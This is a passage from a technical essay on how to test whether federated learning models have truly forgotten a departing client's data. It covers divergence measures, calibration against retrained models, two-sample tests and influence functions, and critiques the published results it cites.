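Pooling a client's examples with other examples can hide a divergence that is concentrated on the client's. If the average divergence is 0.5 on a client's 500 images and zero on the other 49,500, the pooled average is 0.005. So the checker should report each set separately and include, as a baseline, the original model's divergence from the retrained model on the same examples.

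In a federation, different parties hold these sets. Each remaining client can receive both models, compare their outputs on its own data and return the average difference. Only the leaving client can do this for the forget data, unless it hands that data over, and it may have little reason to stay for the test.

Mahdavi and colleagues, who favour judging removal by outputs, found that a score based on accuracy was unstable in their ten-client CIFAR-10 experiment. The score was the accuracy gap between the unlearned and retrained models, divided by the gap between the original and retrained models. Because the original and retrained models were only 0.97 points apart, a 0.3-point shift in the unlearned model's accuracy would change the score by about 0.3.

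On test data, the average KL divergence from the retrained to the unlearned model was 0.0023 nats. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, this means that the probabilities the two models gave to any class differed by at most 3.4 points on average. Their accuracies were 0.37 points apart. (The abstract's figure of 0.60 comes from using the original model's accuracy as the retrained model's.)

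The paper also reports a mean squared difference of 0.087 between the models' raw scores before the softmax step. This measure needs some care because raw scores can differ even when the probabilities are the same. For example, if two models are identical, adding 1 to all ten of one model's raw scores leaves its probabilities unchanged but raises the squared difference between the models from 0 to 10.

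A divergence of 0.0023 is very low for two separately trained networks with about 71% accuracy. If the retrained model gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the unlearned model reverses them, the divergence for that image is 1.76. Fourteen such reversals among the 10,000 test images would push the average above 0.0023. Wei and colleagues saw the probabilities for single examples swing between high and low from one retrained model to the next, so independent training would probably produce many more than fourteen reversals.

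The most likely explanation is that the models were close to begin with, as the relative weight distance of 0.032 also suggests. But the paper is inconsistent about this distance. Its table of method variants gives 1.409, which is very close to √2, the value for perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. In the same table, dropping the rule that gives unaffected clients a zero update changes the distance only to 1.406, so the increase from 0.032 to 0.089 reported in the text is doubtful evidence for that rule. The paper also doesn't report the original model's output divergence, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement came from the removal.

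Another experiment in the same paper shows how much testing on clean data can miss. One malicious client planted a backdoor for a class of its choice.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Images with the pattern that get the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.65% | 84.35% |
| Unlearned | 72.61% | 71.37% |
| Retrained | 72.58% | 9.64% |

On clean images, the accuracies of the original, unlearned and retrained models are within 0.07 percentage points of one another, so a checker who compared outputs only on these images would probably have seen nothing wrong. On images with the pattern, the unlearned and retrained models can have agreed on at most 38%, because their rates of predicting the attacker's class are almost 62 points apart. Unlearning closed only about a sixth of the gap in this rate between the original and retrained models. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend this unlearning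 method as a quick first defence, followed by retraining.

### Moving away from the original model

The same divergences can also serve as training objectives, but then it matters which model they refer to. Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, define approximate unlearning by a "predictive discrepancy" between the unlearned and the retrained model, which should be below a small threshold. Their removal method, f-FUM, has no retrained model to aim at, so it uses the original model as a fixed reference instead:

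1. The leaving client changes the weights so that the predictions on its forget data diverge from the original model's.
2. The remaining clients pull the predictions on their own data back towards the original model's and also train on the correct labels.
3. After several alternations of these two steps, the remaining clients continue alone for some rounds.

As with weights, a model's outputs can move further from the original model's without coming closer to the retrained model's. In the three-client example, an objective that rewards divergence from the original on the forget data scores the overshooting model higher than the retrained one. The second and third steps counteract this, but the objective does not specify how much the outputs on the forget data should change. Since a retrained model usually still classifies most of the leaving client's images correctly, a properly unlearned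 model should agree with the original on many of them.

Karimian and colleagues tried the KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared divergences in the first step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, and for small differences it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, as in the three-client table. Both properties should make the forgetting step gentler. The results were mixed, though, and they concluded that no choice of divergence is best everywhere.

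The paper never reports a value for the predictive discrepancy, though its experiments show why one would have helped. When one of ten clients with clean CIFAR-10 data left, the original model's test accuracy was 78.04%. The Jensen-Shannon version reduced it to 63.16%, while the chi-squared version kept it at 77.66%. An attack that guessed whether images had been in the training data was right 55.20% of the time on the Jensen-Shannon version and 64.60% of the time on the chi-squared version, so judged by the attack alone, the Jensen-Shannon version forgot more.

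Retraining on the other nine clients' data would probably lower accuracy by far less than the 15 points the Jensen-Shannon model lost. If the drop were two points, the Jensen-Shannon model's predictions would differ from the retrained model's on at least 13% of test images. The low attack rate may therefore come partly from general damage to the model. Comparing both versions' outputs on the forget data with those of a retrained model would show which version was closer.

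Karimian and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoor tests, which a model can score well on because it rarely predicts the attacker's class. On CIFAR-100 with five clients, a competing method reduced the attack's success rate to 0.59%, compared with 5.80% for the KL version of f-FUM, but its accuracy on clean images was 44.40%, compared with f-FUM's 50.10%.

### Agreement near the tested examples

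An unlearned model and a retrained model can agree on all the forget data and still disagree on other inputs. For example, two classifiers may each read a single number and answer "positive" above a boundary, which is 0.50 for the unlearned model and 0.60 for the retrained one. They agree on forget examples at 0.30 and 0.62, but at 0.58 only the unlearned model answers "positive".

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared how often unlearned and retrained models correctly labelled very slightly altered copies of the forgotten images. If the unlearned model is correct more often than the retrained one, they call this residual knowledge. Their experiments used centrally trained classifiers that had to forget half the images of one class. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. Models unlearned only by further training on the remaining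 data had about as much of it as the original model.

This matters for privacy because the altered copies may reveal information that the exact images no longer do. Hsu and colleagues give the example of someone who has withdrawn from a face-recognition payment system, which might still accept a slightly changed picture of their face.

They also present a proof that such disagreement is inevitable, even for models that meet the ε and δ definition of forgetting, but its guarantee is weak and the experiments are better evidence. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the proof guarantees a disagreement at or near a given example with a probability of at most about 0.003%. It also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

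For each image, Hsu and colleagues divide the unlearned model's rate of recognising slightly altered copies by the retrained model's rate. They average these ratios and treat an average above 1 as a warning, but the average can exceed 1 even when neither model has seen the images. Suppose a retrained model is equally likely to recognise 50 or 100 of 100 altered copies of an image, depending on its random seed. Comparing two independently retrained models then gives ratios of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5 with equal probability, which average 1.125. The paper sets the retrained model's own value at exactly 1, which is true only when a model is compared with itself. A checker who adds slightly altered copies to the forget data should therefore also run them through a second retrained model, and see whether the unlearned model recognises more of them than the second model does.

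## Telling a failure to forget from ordinary retraining variation

Comparing retrained models with one another helps with any measure, not only those that use altered copies of the forget data. If the outputs of two retrained models are typically 0.40 apart, an unlearned model at a distance of 0.42 from them is within ordinary variation. If they are typically 0.10 apart, a distance of 0.42 is unlikely to be due to chance.

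### Calibrating a measure with several retrained models

The checker trains K models on the remaining data, with the same settings but fresh random choices. For measures that need only one model at a time, such as accuracy on the forget data, the checker ranks the unlearned model's score among the K retrained scores. After a perfect removal, the unlearned model is another draw from the same distribution, so it has the highest of the K + 1 scores with probability 1/(K + 1). With three retrained models that probability is 25%, so a score above all of them is weak evidence of a failure to forget. Bringing the probability down to 5% takes 19 retrained models, or 39 if an unusually low score also counts.

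Assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution lets an evaluator estimate the range of retraining variation from only a few models. The three retrained CIFAR-10 models of Wei and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 79.94% on the forget data, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points. On this assumption, a fourth retrained model's accuracy would fall between 76.1% and 83.8% in 95% of cases. Ten retrained models with the same standard deviation would narrow the range to about 1.8 points either side of the mean.

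When a measure compares two models, distances that share a model are not independent, so the checker can average the distance from each model, including the unlearned one, to all the others and rank these averages. The 1/(K + 1) rule applies again.

The original model should go through the same procedure. If it also falls within the range of the retrained models, the measure cannot detect the client's influence, so a pass for the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting. The weight distances between independently trained networks that Wei and colleagues reported have this problem.

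Calibration also requires variation between retraining runs. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) points out that deterministic training always produces the same retrained model, which a test can trivially tell apart from any other distribution. In the three-client example, retraining gives only 0.619, so the one-step model at 0.600 falls outside the range even though the difference hardly matters. The paper therefore applies its removal procedure to the retrained model too, with nothing to delete, and compares the two results.

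A fixed threshold avoids repeated retraining, but it can fail models that have nothing wrong with them. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to models from five open architecture families, then used a fixed threshold to test whether a model still had the facts it was supposed to keep. Models that had these facts by construction failed in 41 of 45 combinations of model and random seed.

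### How the NeurIPS competition measured distinguishability

The unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023 used many more repeated runs. The organisers ran each submitted removal method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. The model was a ResNet-18 that predicted which of ten age groups a person belonged to. The forget data were about 2% of the training images, and no person appeared in both the forget data and the remaining data.

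Triantafillou and colleagues compared the models' outputs rather than their millions of weights. For each forget image, they took the probability that each model gave to the correct age group and converted it to log-odds, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. This produced two sets of 512 numbers per image, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models.

A simple attack tries to tell the sets apart with a threshold, for example by calling every model above it "unlearned". Let a be the share of retrained models that the attack wrongly calls unlearned, and b the share of unlearned models that it wrongly calls retrained. The ε and δ definition of forgetting applies to every set of models, including the set above the threshold, so it requires

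1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ

Solving for ε gives a lower limit, and exchanging the two kinds of model gives another. The estimate is the larger one:

ε̂ = max( ln((1 − δ − b)/a), ln((1 − δ − a)/b) )

If an attack mislabels 10% of the retrained models and 30% of the unlearned models, and δ is zero, the two limits are 1.95 and 1.10, so ε̂ is the larger, 1.95. For each image, the evaluation tries many single thresholds, as well as pairs that select the values between them, and keeps the largest estimate. The pairs are needed because some removal methods produce values bunched in the middle of the retrained models' range.

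Each forget image gets points that halve with every 0.5 increase in ε̂, and the forgetting score is the average over these images. The final score multiplies the forgetting score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, once for the remaining data and once for test data. This lowers the score of a method that forgets by ruining the model's accuracy.

Choosing the best threshold after seeing the data makes ε̂ too high when there are few models. With three unlearned and three retrained models from the same distribution, a single threshold separates them perfectly by chance 10% of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. With 512 of each, this almost never happens, and the largest finite estimate is about 6.2.

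After the competition, the organisers repeated the evaluation with 1,024 models of each kind and compared seven leading entries with existing methods. Several entries beat the existing methods on both forgetting and the final score. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers before retraining on the remaining data, but lost the most points for accuracy.

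The gap in accuracy on the forget data was a poor substitute for the forgetting score, because several methods had similar gaps but very different scores. Simply continuing to train on the remaining data did badly on both measures. Its accuracy on the forget data was 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retraining.

To obtain confidence intervals, the full evaluation repeated everything 20 times with fresh models, which required 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models. Resampling from a smaller pool cut this to 8,192 of each and preserved the ranking of the methods. The competition had started all 512 removals from a single original model, which led it to underestimate one of the leading entries. Lanyon and colleagues found the same weakness in common practice.

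No federation could retrain thousands of times for one departing client. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate removal. They suggest evaluating a method once and then using it for many requests, but this works only if its performance carries over. On a dataset of handwritten characters, some of the leading entries still did well after light tuning, but the organisers found no good settings for one of them among those they tried.

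The competition's ε̂ is an estimate with no guaranteed error rate, and a low value means only that these attacks failed. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) instead constructs a hypothesis test for the case where δ is zero. The test can reject the claim that a method's ε is below a given value, with a controlled probability of rejecting a true claim, but it cannot confirm the claim.

### Two-sample tests with f-divergences

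Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, presented at the AISTATS conference, test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Their tests measure the difference with an f-divergence:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σᵢ qᵢ · f(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when P and Q are equal. Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. For the hockey-stick divergence, f(t) is zero up to a limit γ and then rises in a straight line, like the outline of a hockey stick. The formula becomes

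HS_γ(P‖Q) = Σᵢ max(pᵢ − γ · qᵢ, 0)

With γ = e^ε, this is the smallest δ for which P meets one half of the ε and δ definition, and swapping P and Q gives the smallest δ for the other half. In an earlier example, a removal method produced four possible models with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and retraining produced them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.4 at ε = 0 and about 0.13 at ε = 1. It reaches zero at ε = ln 4, or about 1.39, because no model is more than four times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

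The probabilities are unknown in practice, so Ribero and colleagues use some of the samples to estimate the ratio p/q at any point. The estimate uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are. They then find the share of the remaining samples from each distribution that fall where the estimated ratio is at least γ. The statistic is the share from P minus γ times the share from Q.

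A permutation test turns the statistic into a decision:

1. Pool the samples from both procedures and compute the statistic with the true labels, "unlearned" and "retrained".
2. Shuffle the labels B times and recompute the statistic each time.
3. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the true one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.
4. Reject the hypothesis of equal distributions if the p-value is at most 0.05.

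If the two distributions are the same, the true labelling is no more likely than any shuffled one to give an extreme value. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any statistic and any number of samples. For example, if three unlearned models all have higher accuracy on the forget data than three retrained ones, only 1 of the 20 ways to split the six models gives a difference this large in that direction, so the p-value is 0.05.

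This works only if the samples are independent, so each unlearned model should come from its own original model. The guarantee also covers only identical distributions. When ε is above zero, two distributions can differ and still be within the permitted limit, but shuffling the labels does not reproduce that case.

### Why a correct test rejects harmless differences

Ribero and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the probability of missing a given difference falls to zero as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, such a test will detect any difference, including ones unrelated to the forget data.

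They demonstrated this with a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, removing the influence of ten randomly chosen images. They tried four simplified removal methods and two harmless controls, which retrained the model without the ten images but with either half as many passes over the data or twice the batch size. For each procedure they trained 5,000 models, divided them into ten groups of 500, and ran every test once per group. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected. The section after next explains the three-sample test in the last column.

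| Models tested | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, double batch size | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

At ε = 0, the hockey-stick test rejected every model, including both controls, which had never used the ten images. Allowing a small difference (ε = 0.1) made the results worse in one respect, because the test then rejected the models with half the passes every time but the pruned models only once in ten runs.

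These rejections came from changes to the training procedure. A change of random seed alone would not have caused them, because models retrained with identical settings come from the same distribution, so the test would reject them at most 5% of the time. This is a problem for a federation because the server may be unable to repeat the original procedure exactly after a client has left. Other clients may have dropped out or changed their hardware. The retrained models used for calibration should therefore cover whatever procedural differences the checker is willing to treat as harmless.

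A pass can also be misleading if the test has too little power, as a test based on the KL divergence did at ε = 0. It never rejected the pruned, dampened or random-label models, although the hockey-stick test rejected all three every time.

Ribero and colleagues suggest a better hypothesis, that the unlearned models match the result of some procedure that trains without the forget data. Nobody has a practical test for it yet.

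### When removal cannot match retraining

Some removal methods can't realistically be expected to match retraining. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget data and have no record of how the model was trained. They prove that such a method cannot in general bring two models with different training histories to the same retrained target.

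The proof uses linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty that keeps each stage close to the previous one. They end with different weights. Both then take the same gradient steps to raise their squared loss on the forget data. Each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than one in the directions the forget data cover. If their predictions start 0.1 apart and the factor is 1.1, they are 0.26 apart after 10 steps and 11.7 apart after 50. Once the gap is large enough, at most one of the models can be close to the retrained model.

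The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because raising a squared loss without limit eventually moves almost any model away from any fixed target. In practice, it matters more whether training history has an effect within the first few steps. Yu and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four stages of further training, but the stage to be forgotten came first, second, third or last.

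The same removal had very different effects depending on the order of training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and plain gradient ascent, the log-probability of the responses to be forgotten fell by 14.9 when they had come first in training and by 2.9 when they had come last. In some models, the change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The experiments did not include retrained models, so they do not show how far each model was from that target.

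In a federation, a client that took part mainly in the last rounds may likewise be harder to remove by local steps than one that left long ago. But the result does not cover methods that use the remaining data, prepare for removal during training or carry a formal guarantee. This excludes methods such as that of Halimi and colleagues, in which the other clients continue training after the removal.

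In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a summary for Google Research, Ribero (2026) calls the finding a "permanent footprint" of the deleted data. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, because an unlearned model can also differ from a retrained one if the removal damaged it, even when no trace of the client is left.

### Closer to the retrained or to the original model?

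Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a relative test with three sets of models: original, unlearned and retrained. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is the average similarity within each of two sets minus twice the average similarity between them. The hypothesis under test is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

and a rejection means that the unlearned models are closer to the original ones. The test takes the difference between the two squared discrepancies, divides it by its standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. Unlike the permutation test, it controls false alarms only approximately, in large samples.

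Both harmless controls passed in every run. Of the four removal methods, only random labels passed, and the other three failed every time. The methods were simplified to change only the last two layers of the network, so the results are weak evidence of how well they work at their best. The results do suggest that even ten images left a measurable trace, because if the original and retrained models had the same distribution, both distances would be equal and the test would rarely reject.

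The relative test tolerates harmless variation by setting a much lower standard. A model passes if its weight is closer to the retrained weight than to the original. In the three-client example, the original weight is 0 and the retrained weight is 0.619. A model at 0.35 would pass with 43% of the necessary change still missing. Any weight above 0.619 would also pass, whether it is the overshooting model's 1.238 or a weight of 5.

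The success of random labels is suspect for the same reason, since this method did worst on output distance in Andreou and colleagues' experiments. A method may be able to pass just by moving the outputs far from the original model's.

A test can also miss a trace that lies outside what it measures. Ribero warns that MMD detects broad shifts well but may overlook a change confined to a few outputs. Yang and Yeung found a similar gap when they used only questions from training to compare models with a retrained reference. Methods rated as adequate by this comparison still left knowledge that showed up on held-out questions about the same facts. On those questions, the resulting models scored 2.82 nats below a model that had never learned the facts.

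The test's null hypothesis is that removal worked, so a checker with only a few models will seldom reject it. If the null hypothesis were instead that removal failed, passing would require evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the retrained ones, and having too few models would lead to a failure instead of a pass.

### The normalised forgetting score

A number that shows how much of the way a removal has gone is more informative than the side of the midpoint it ended on. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* defines such a number from accuracy on the forget data:

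score = (original − unlearned) / (original − retrained)

The score is 0 if the removal changed nothing, 1 if accuracy matches the retrained model's, and above 1 if accuracy fell below that level. The same formula works for other measures, such as the loss on client C's labels, which gives a score of 0.96 for the one-step model and 2.37 for the overshooting model.

The score's weakness is its small denominator, which also made the accuracy score of Mahdavi and colleagues unstable. Suppose the original model classifies 81% of the forget data correctly and the unlearned model 80%. With the three retrained models of Wei and colleagues as references, the score is 0.52, 1.39 or 1.96. The same unlearned model appears to have gone about half as far as it should, or about twice as far, depending on which random seed produced the reference. If the retrained model is more accurate than the original,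 the denominator is negative and the score is meaningless.

When the score is near 1, its standard deviation is roughly

√(s_unlearned² + s_retrained²) / (original − retrained)

where s is the standard deviation of each model's accuracy. If both are 0.77 points, the score varies by about 0.11 when the gap between the original and the retrained model is 10 points, and by about 1.1 when the gap is 1 point.

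The effect appears in published experiments that removed one of five clients and repeated each removal 20 times. In one setting, each client had a class that no other client held, and in the other, the clients had moderately different mixtures of classes.

| Data | Gap between original and retrained, in points | Standard deviation of unlearned accuracy, in points | Normalised forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
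| FashionMNIST, exclusive classes | 98.7 | 15.2 | 0.88 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, exclusive classes | 69.5 | 9.6 | 0.85 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed classes | 37.2 | 6.2 | 0.90 ± 0.16 |
| FashionMNIST, mixed classes | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0.93 ± 0.28 |

The score varied most in the last row because the gap was smallest there, even though the unlearned model's accuracy was steadiest. These scores are also somewhat better than a server could normally expect, because the researchers chose how many weights to reset by finding the best combination of forgetting score and test accuracy. Both were measured against the retrained model, which a server would not normally have.

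When clients hold similar data, the gap in accuracy can almost disappear. For that case, the paper replaces accuracy on the forget data with the success rate of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. On FashionMNIST, the attack was right 59.92% of the time on the original model and 55.36% on the retrained one. This gap is only 4.56 percentage points, so a one-point change in the attack's success on the unlearned model still moves the score by 0.22.

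Averaging over several retrained models before dividing makes the denominator steadier, but it will still be close to zero if the client had almost no effect on the original model. If the original model's accuracy is within the range of the retrained models' accuracies, there is no clear gap to divide by, and the plain difference between the unlearned and retrained accuracies, reported with its uncertainty, is less misleading than the score.

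## Estimating a client's remaining influence

Most checks in the previous section require several retrained models, and some require hundreds. An influence function estimates what retraining would change, using only the current model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points that dominate a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, where it traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

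### Reweighting one example

Let L(w) be the average loss over all n training examples, and suppose that training has reached the weights w* that minimize it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

L(w) + ε · ℓ(w; z)

The minimum moves to new weights w(ε), where the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇L(w(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(w(ε); z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

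H · (dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(w*; z) = 0

where H is the Hessian of L, its matrix of second derivatives. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence function:

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*; z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by about

(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*; z)

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' "resistance" to the removal of an example. An example has a large influence if its gradient points in a direction in which the rest of the data barely constrain the weights.

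The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks usually meet neither condition.

### Influence on the weights, on a test example and on itself

The formula above gives the influence on the weights. By the chain rule, the influence of z on the loss for some test example is

−∇ℓ(w*; z_test) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*; z)

A client's estimated influence depends heavily on the test example. Koh and Liang removed all but four of the children from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict readmission to hospital. Three of those four children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. For one such child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A small client can therefore strongly affect a few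 predictions and barely affect the rest.

Setting the test example equal to z gives the influence of z on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would do on z if it had not trained on it. Koh and Liang used this to find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter. Inspecting the emails with the highest influence first found the flipped labels faster than inspecting those with the highest loss first.

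The survey *Federated Unlearning* sets a target of zero for influence on the forget data but gives no formula. It takes the measure from Gao and colleagues, who name influence as one of their four checks. The survey gives the measure a range from minus to plus infinity. This rules out the own-loss version, which never changes sign at a minimum, but a checker still has to choose between the other two versions.

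Sign and scale also vary between papers. In Koh and Liang's formula, a negative value means that extra weight on z lowers the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign and then standardizes the scores over the training set. This makes their average zero whether or not the model has forgotten the client, so standardized scores can't be compared with a target of zero.

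### From one example to a whole client

For a client, the estimate adds up the gradients of all its examples. Koh and Liang left open whether this would work, because the method depends on the model not changing much. Their example was the effect of one hospital's patients on a model.

In the three-client example, client C's eight negative labels each have a gradient of 0.5 at the original model, and its two positive labels each have a gradient of −0.5, for a total of 3. The curvature is 0.25 per label, or 7.5 over all 30 labels. The formula therefore predicts a shift of 3/7.5 = 0.40, but the true shift is 0.619.

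Part of the shortfall is because the Hessian still includes the labels being removed. Using only the curvature of A and B, which is 5, gives a predicted shift of 3/5 = 0.60. This is the Newton step that produced the one-step unlearned model. Wei and colleagues also use the remaining data's Hessian in their theoretical analysis of client removal.

| | Shift in the weight | Change in average loss on C's labels | Change in average loss on A's and B's labels |
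|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, all clients' curvature | 0.40 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Estimate, remaining clients' curvature | 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.09 |
| Actual retraining | 0.619 | +0.233 | −0.046 |

Even with a nearly correct shift, the estimated changes in loss are noticeably inaccurate. The estimates follow a straight line, but the loss curves upwards, so the true change is higher in both columns.

The choice of Hessian matters less for smaller clients. If all examples have similar curvature and the leaving client holds a share P of them, the two predicted shifts differ by a factor of 1/(1 − P). This factor is 1.5 for client C, 1.11 for one of ten equal clients and 1.01 for one of a hundred.

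A second-order term can also reduce the error. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) develops one for groups of examples, because removing a group can move the weights too far for a first-order estimate to be accurate. In the three-client example, the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.53.

The gradients within a client can also cancel. Client B has five positive and five negative labels, so its gradients at the original model add up to zero, and its predicted influence on the weight is zero. This prediction is correct, since a model trained on A and C alone also predicts 0.50. But B took part in every round, so even an accurate influence of zero does not show that a client's data was not used in training.

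### Computing with curvature that nobody holds

A ResNet-18's Hessian is far too large to store or invert, but the checker only needs the product H⁻¹g for a gradient g. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by any vector without forming the matrix, with about as much computation as a gradient takes. Koh and Liang describe two ways to compute H⁻¹g from these products.

The first, conjugate gradient, looks for a vector v that satisfies Hv = g and improves it step by step, with one pass over the training data per step. The second starts from v = g and repeats

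v ← g + v − Hv

using the Hessian of one randomly drawn example each time. With the three-client values g = 0.3 and H = 0.25, v goes from 0.3 to 0.525, then to 0.694, and approaches the correct 1.2. The method converges only if no curvature is too large, so the loss may have to be scaled down first. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps on a dataset of 55,000 images and got accurate estimates.

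Conjugate gradient converges slowly if the curvature differs greatly between directions. Mahdavi and colleagues, whose removal method uses it, quote the standard bound on the relative error after k steps:

2 · ( (√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1) )^k

where κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Mahdavi and colleagues used ten steps. With κ = 100, the bound is then 27%. With κ = 10,000 it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

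A neural network's loss has zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used 0.01, as did Mahdavi and colleagues. This stabilizes the calculation but shrinks the estimated influence along flat directions. With that constant, the estimate is about 100 times too small where the true curvature is 0.0001. Wei and colleagues argue that what a network memorizes about single examples sits mainly in weights that matter little for the remaining data. If so, damping may suppress much of the influence the checker is looking for.

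A federation adds the problem that the Hessian depends on every client's data. The clients can get around this together, because the full product is a weighted average of products that each client can compute alone:

Hv = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Hₖv

Every step of conjugate gradient then requires a round of communication with all the clients, some of which may have gone offline. Those still online also receive the vector v, which starts out as the leaving client's gradient. According to the survey, gradients can leak information about the data used to compute them.

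Mahdavi and colleagues avoid the communication by having the leaving client use only its own curvature. This makes no difference in the three-client example, because all clients have the same curvature per label at the original model. In general, though, it leaves out the other clients' curvature, which limits how far the weights move when the client is removed. A client with only pictures of cats cannot tell from its own data how strongly the other clients' pictures of dogs constrain the weights.

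The printed update also has the wrong sign for removal, so it gives the data more weight. Without damping or the cap on its size, it would move the three-client weight from 0 to −0.40, away from the retrained value of 0.619. The software may use the correct sign, but anyone who implements the method from the paper needs to reverse the printed sign.

The server can also estimate the curvature from past updates. The survey describes FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, in which the server stores the clients' updates and uses them to approximate the Hessian. The approximation drifts, so the server requests exact updates from the clients at the start, at regular intervals, whenever an estimate looks abnormally large, and at the end.

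### Testing the target of zero on a retrained model

Removing data that a model never used would change nothing, so after complete forgetting, the true effect of removing the data is zero. The survey's target is probably based on this reasoning. But the formula uses only weights, data and curvature, and none of these shows whether the model was trained on the data.

In the three-client example, the gradients of client C's labels add up to 4.5 at the retrained model, which has never used those labels. The curvature of A's and B's labels is 4.55, so C's influence is 0.99, larger than at the original model. This number estimates how far C's data would move the model if it were added to training now.

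The second column below gives this score for each model. The third column gives the result of the same calculation using the gradients of A and B instead of C's, which estimates how far the model still is from the retrained one.

| Model | Score from C's gradients | Score from A's and B's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0 |
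| Unlearned, overshooting | 1.65 | −0.72 |
| Model that fits C's labels best | 0 | 2.81 |

With client C's gradients and a target of zero, the model that fits C's labels as closely as possible ranks first in the table, with a predicted probability of 0.20. The original model ranks second, and the retrained model is near the bottom. A checker who follows this target would therefore pick the model most influenced by client C.

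Something similar is likely in neural networks. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang show that an example's influence is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label, so examples that a model fits confidently have very small gradients. Wei and colleagues' original model was much more accurate on the forget data than their retrained models were, so its gradients on those data were probably much smaller. The inverse Hessian can offset some of this difference, because a confident model's loss also has less curvature.

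The score from A's and B's gradients should be zero after successful forgetting, at least when the loss has a single minimum. The two scores agree at the original model because all the gradients there add up to zero. At other models, only the gradients of the remaining data show whether the model has reached the point where retraining would end. The score is the Newton-step version of the gradient bound on weight distance, and it is just as unreliable for neural networks, whose loss has many minima.

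If a checker has a retrained model, that model's score for C can serve as the target. The one-step model's 0.97 is close to the retrained model's 0.99, while the original and overshooting models' scores are much further away. But the checker could also compare outputs with the retrained model directly, which is simpler and does not require a Hessian.

The check can also be circular, because several removal methods, including the one-step method, update the weights with an influence estimate. If a checker uses the same formula to predict how far the weights should have moved, the one-step model will match the prediction of 0.60 exactly, even though it is 0.019 short of the retrained model. Any error in the Hessian would affect both the removal and the check.

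### Fisher-information scores

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a score that takes less computation and needs neither a retrained model nor a matrix inverse. It uses the Fisher information, which Golatkar and colleagues used to decide where to add noise. For each weight, the Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label. Becker and Liebig sum it over all the weights for the forget data and take the reciprocal as the score. A high score is supposed to mean that the model exposes little information about those data.

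There are two common ways to compute the Fisher information. One takes the labels from the data, and the other averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For client C they give these values:

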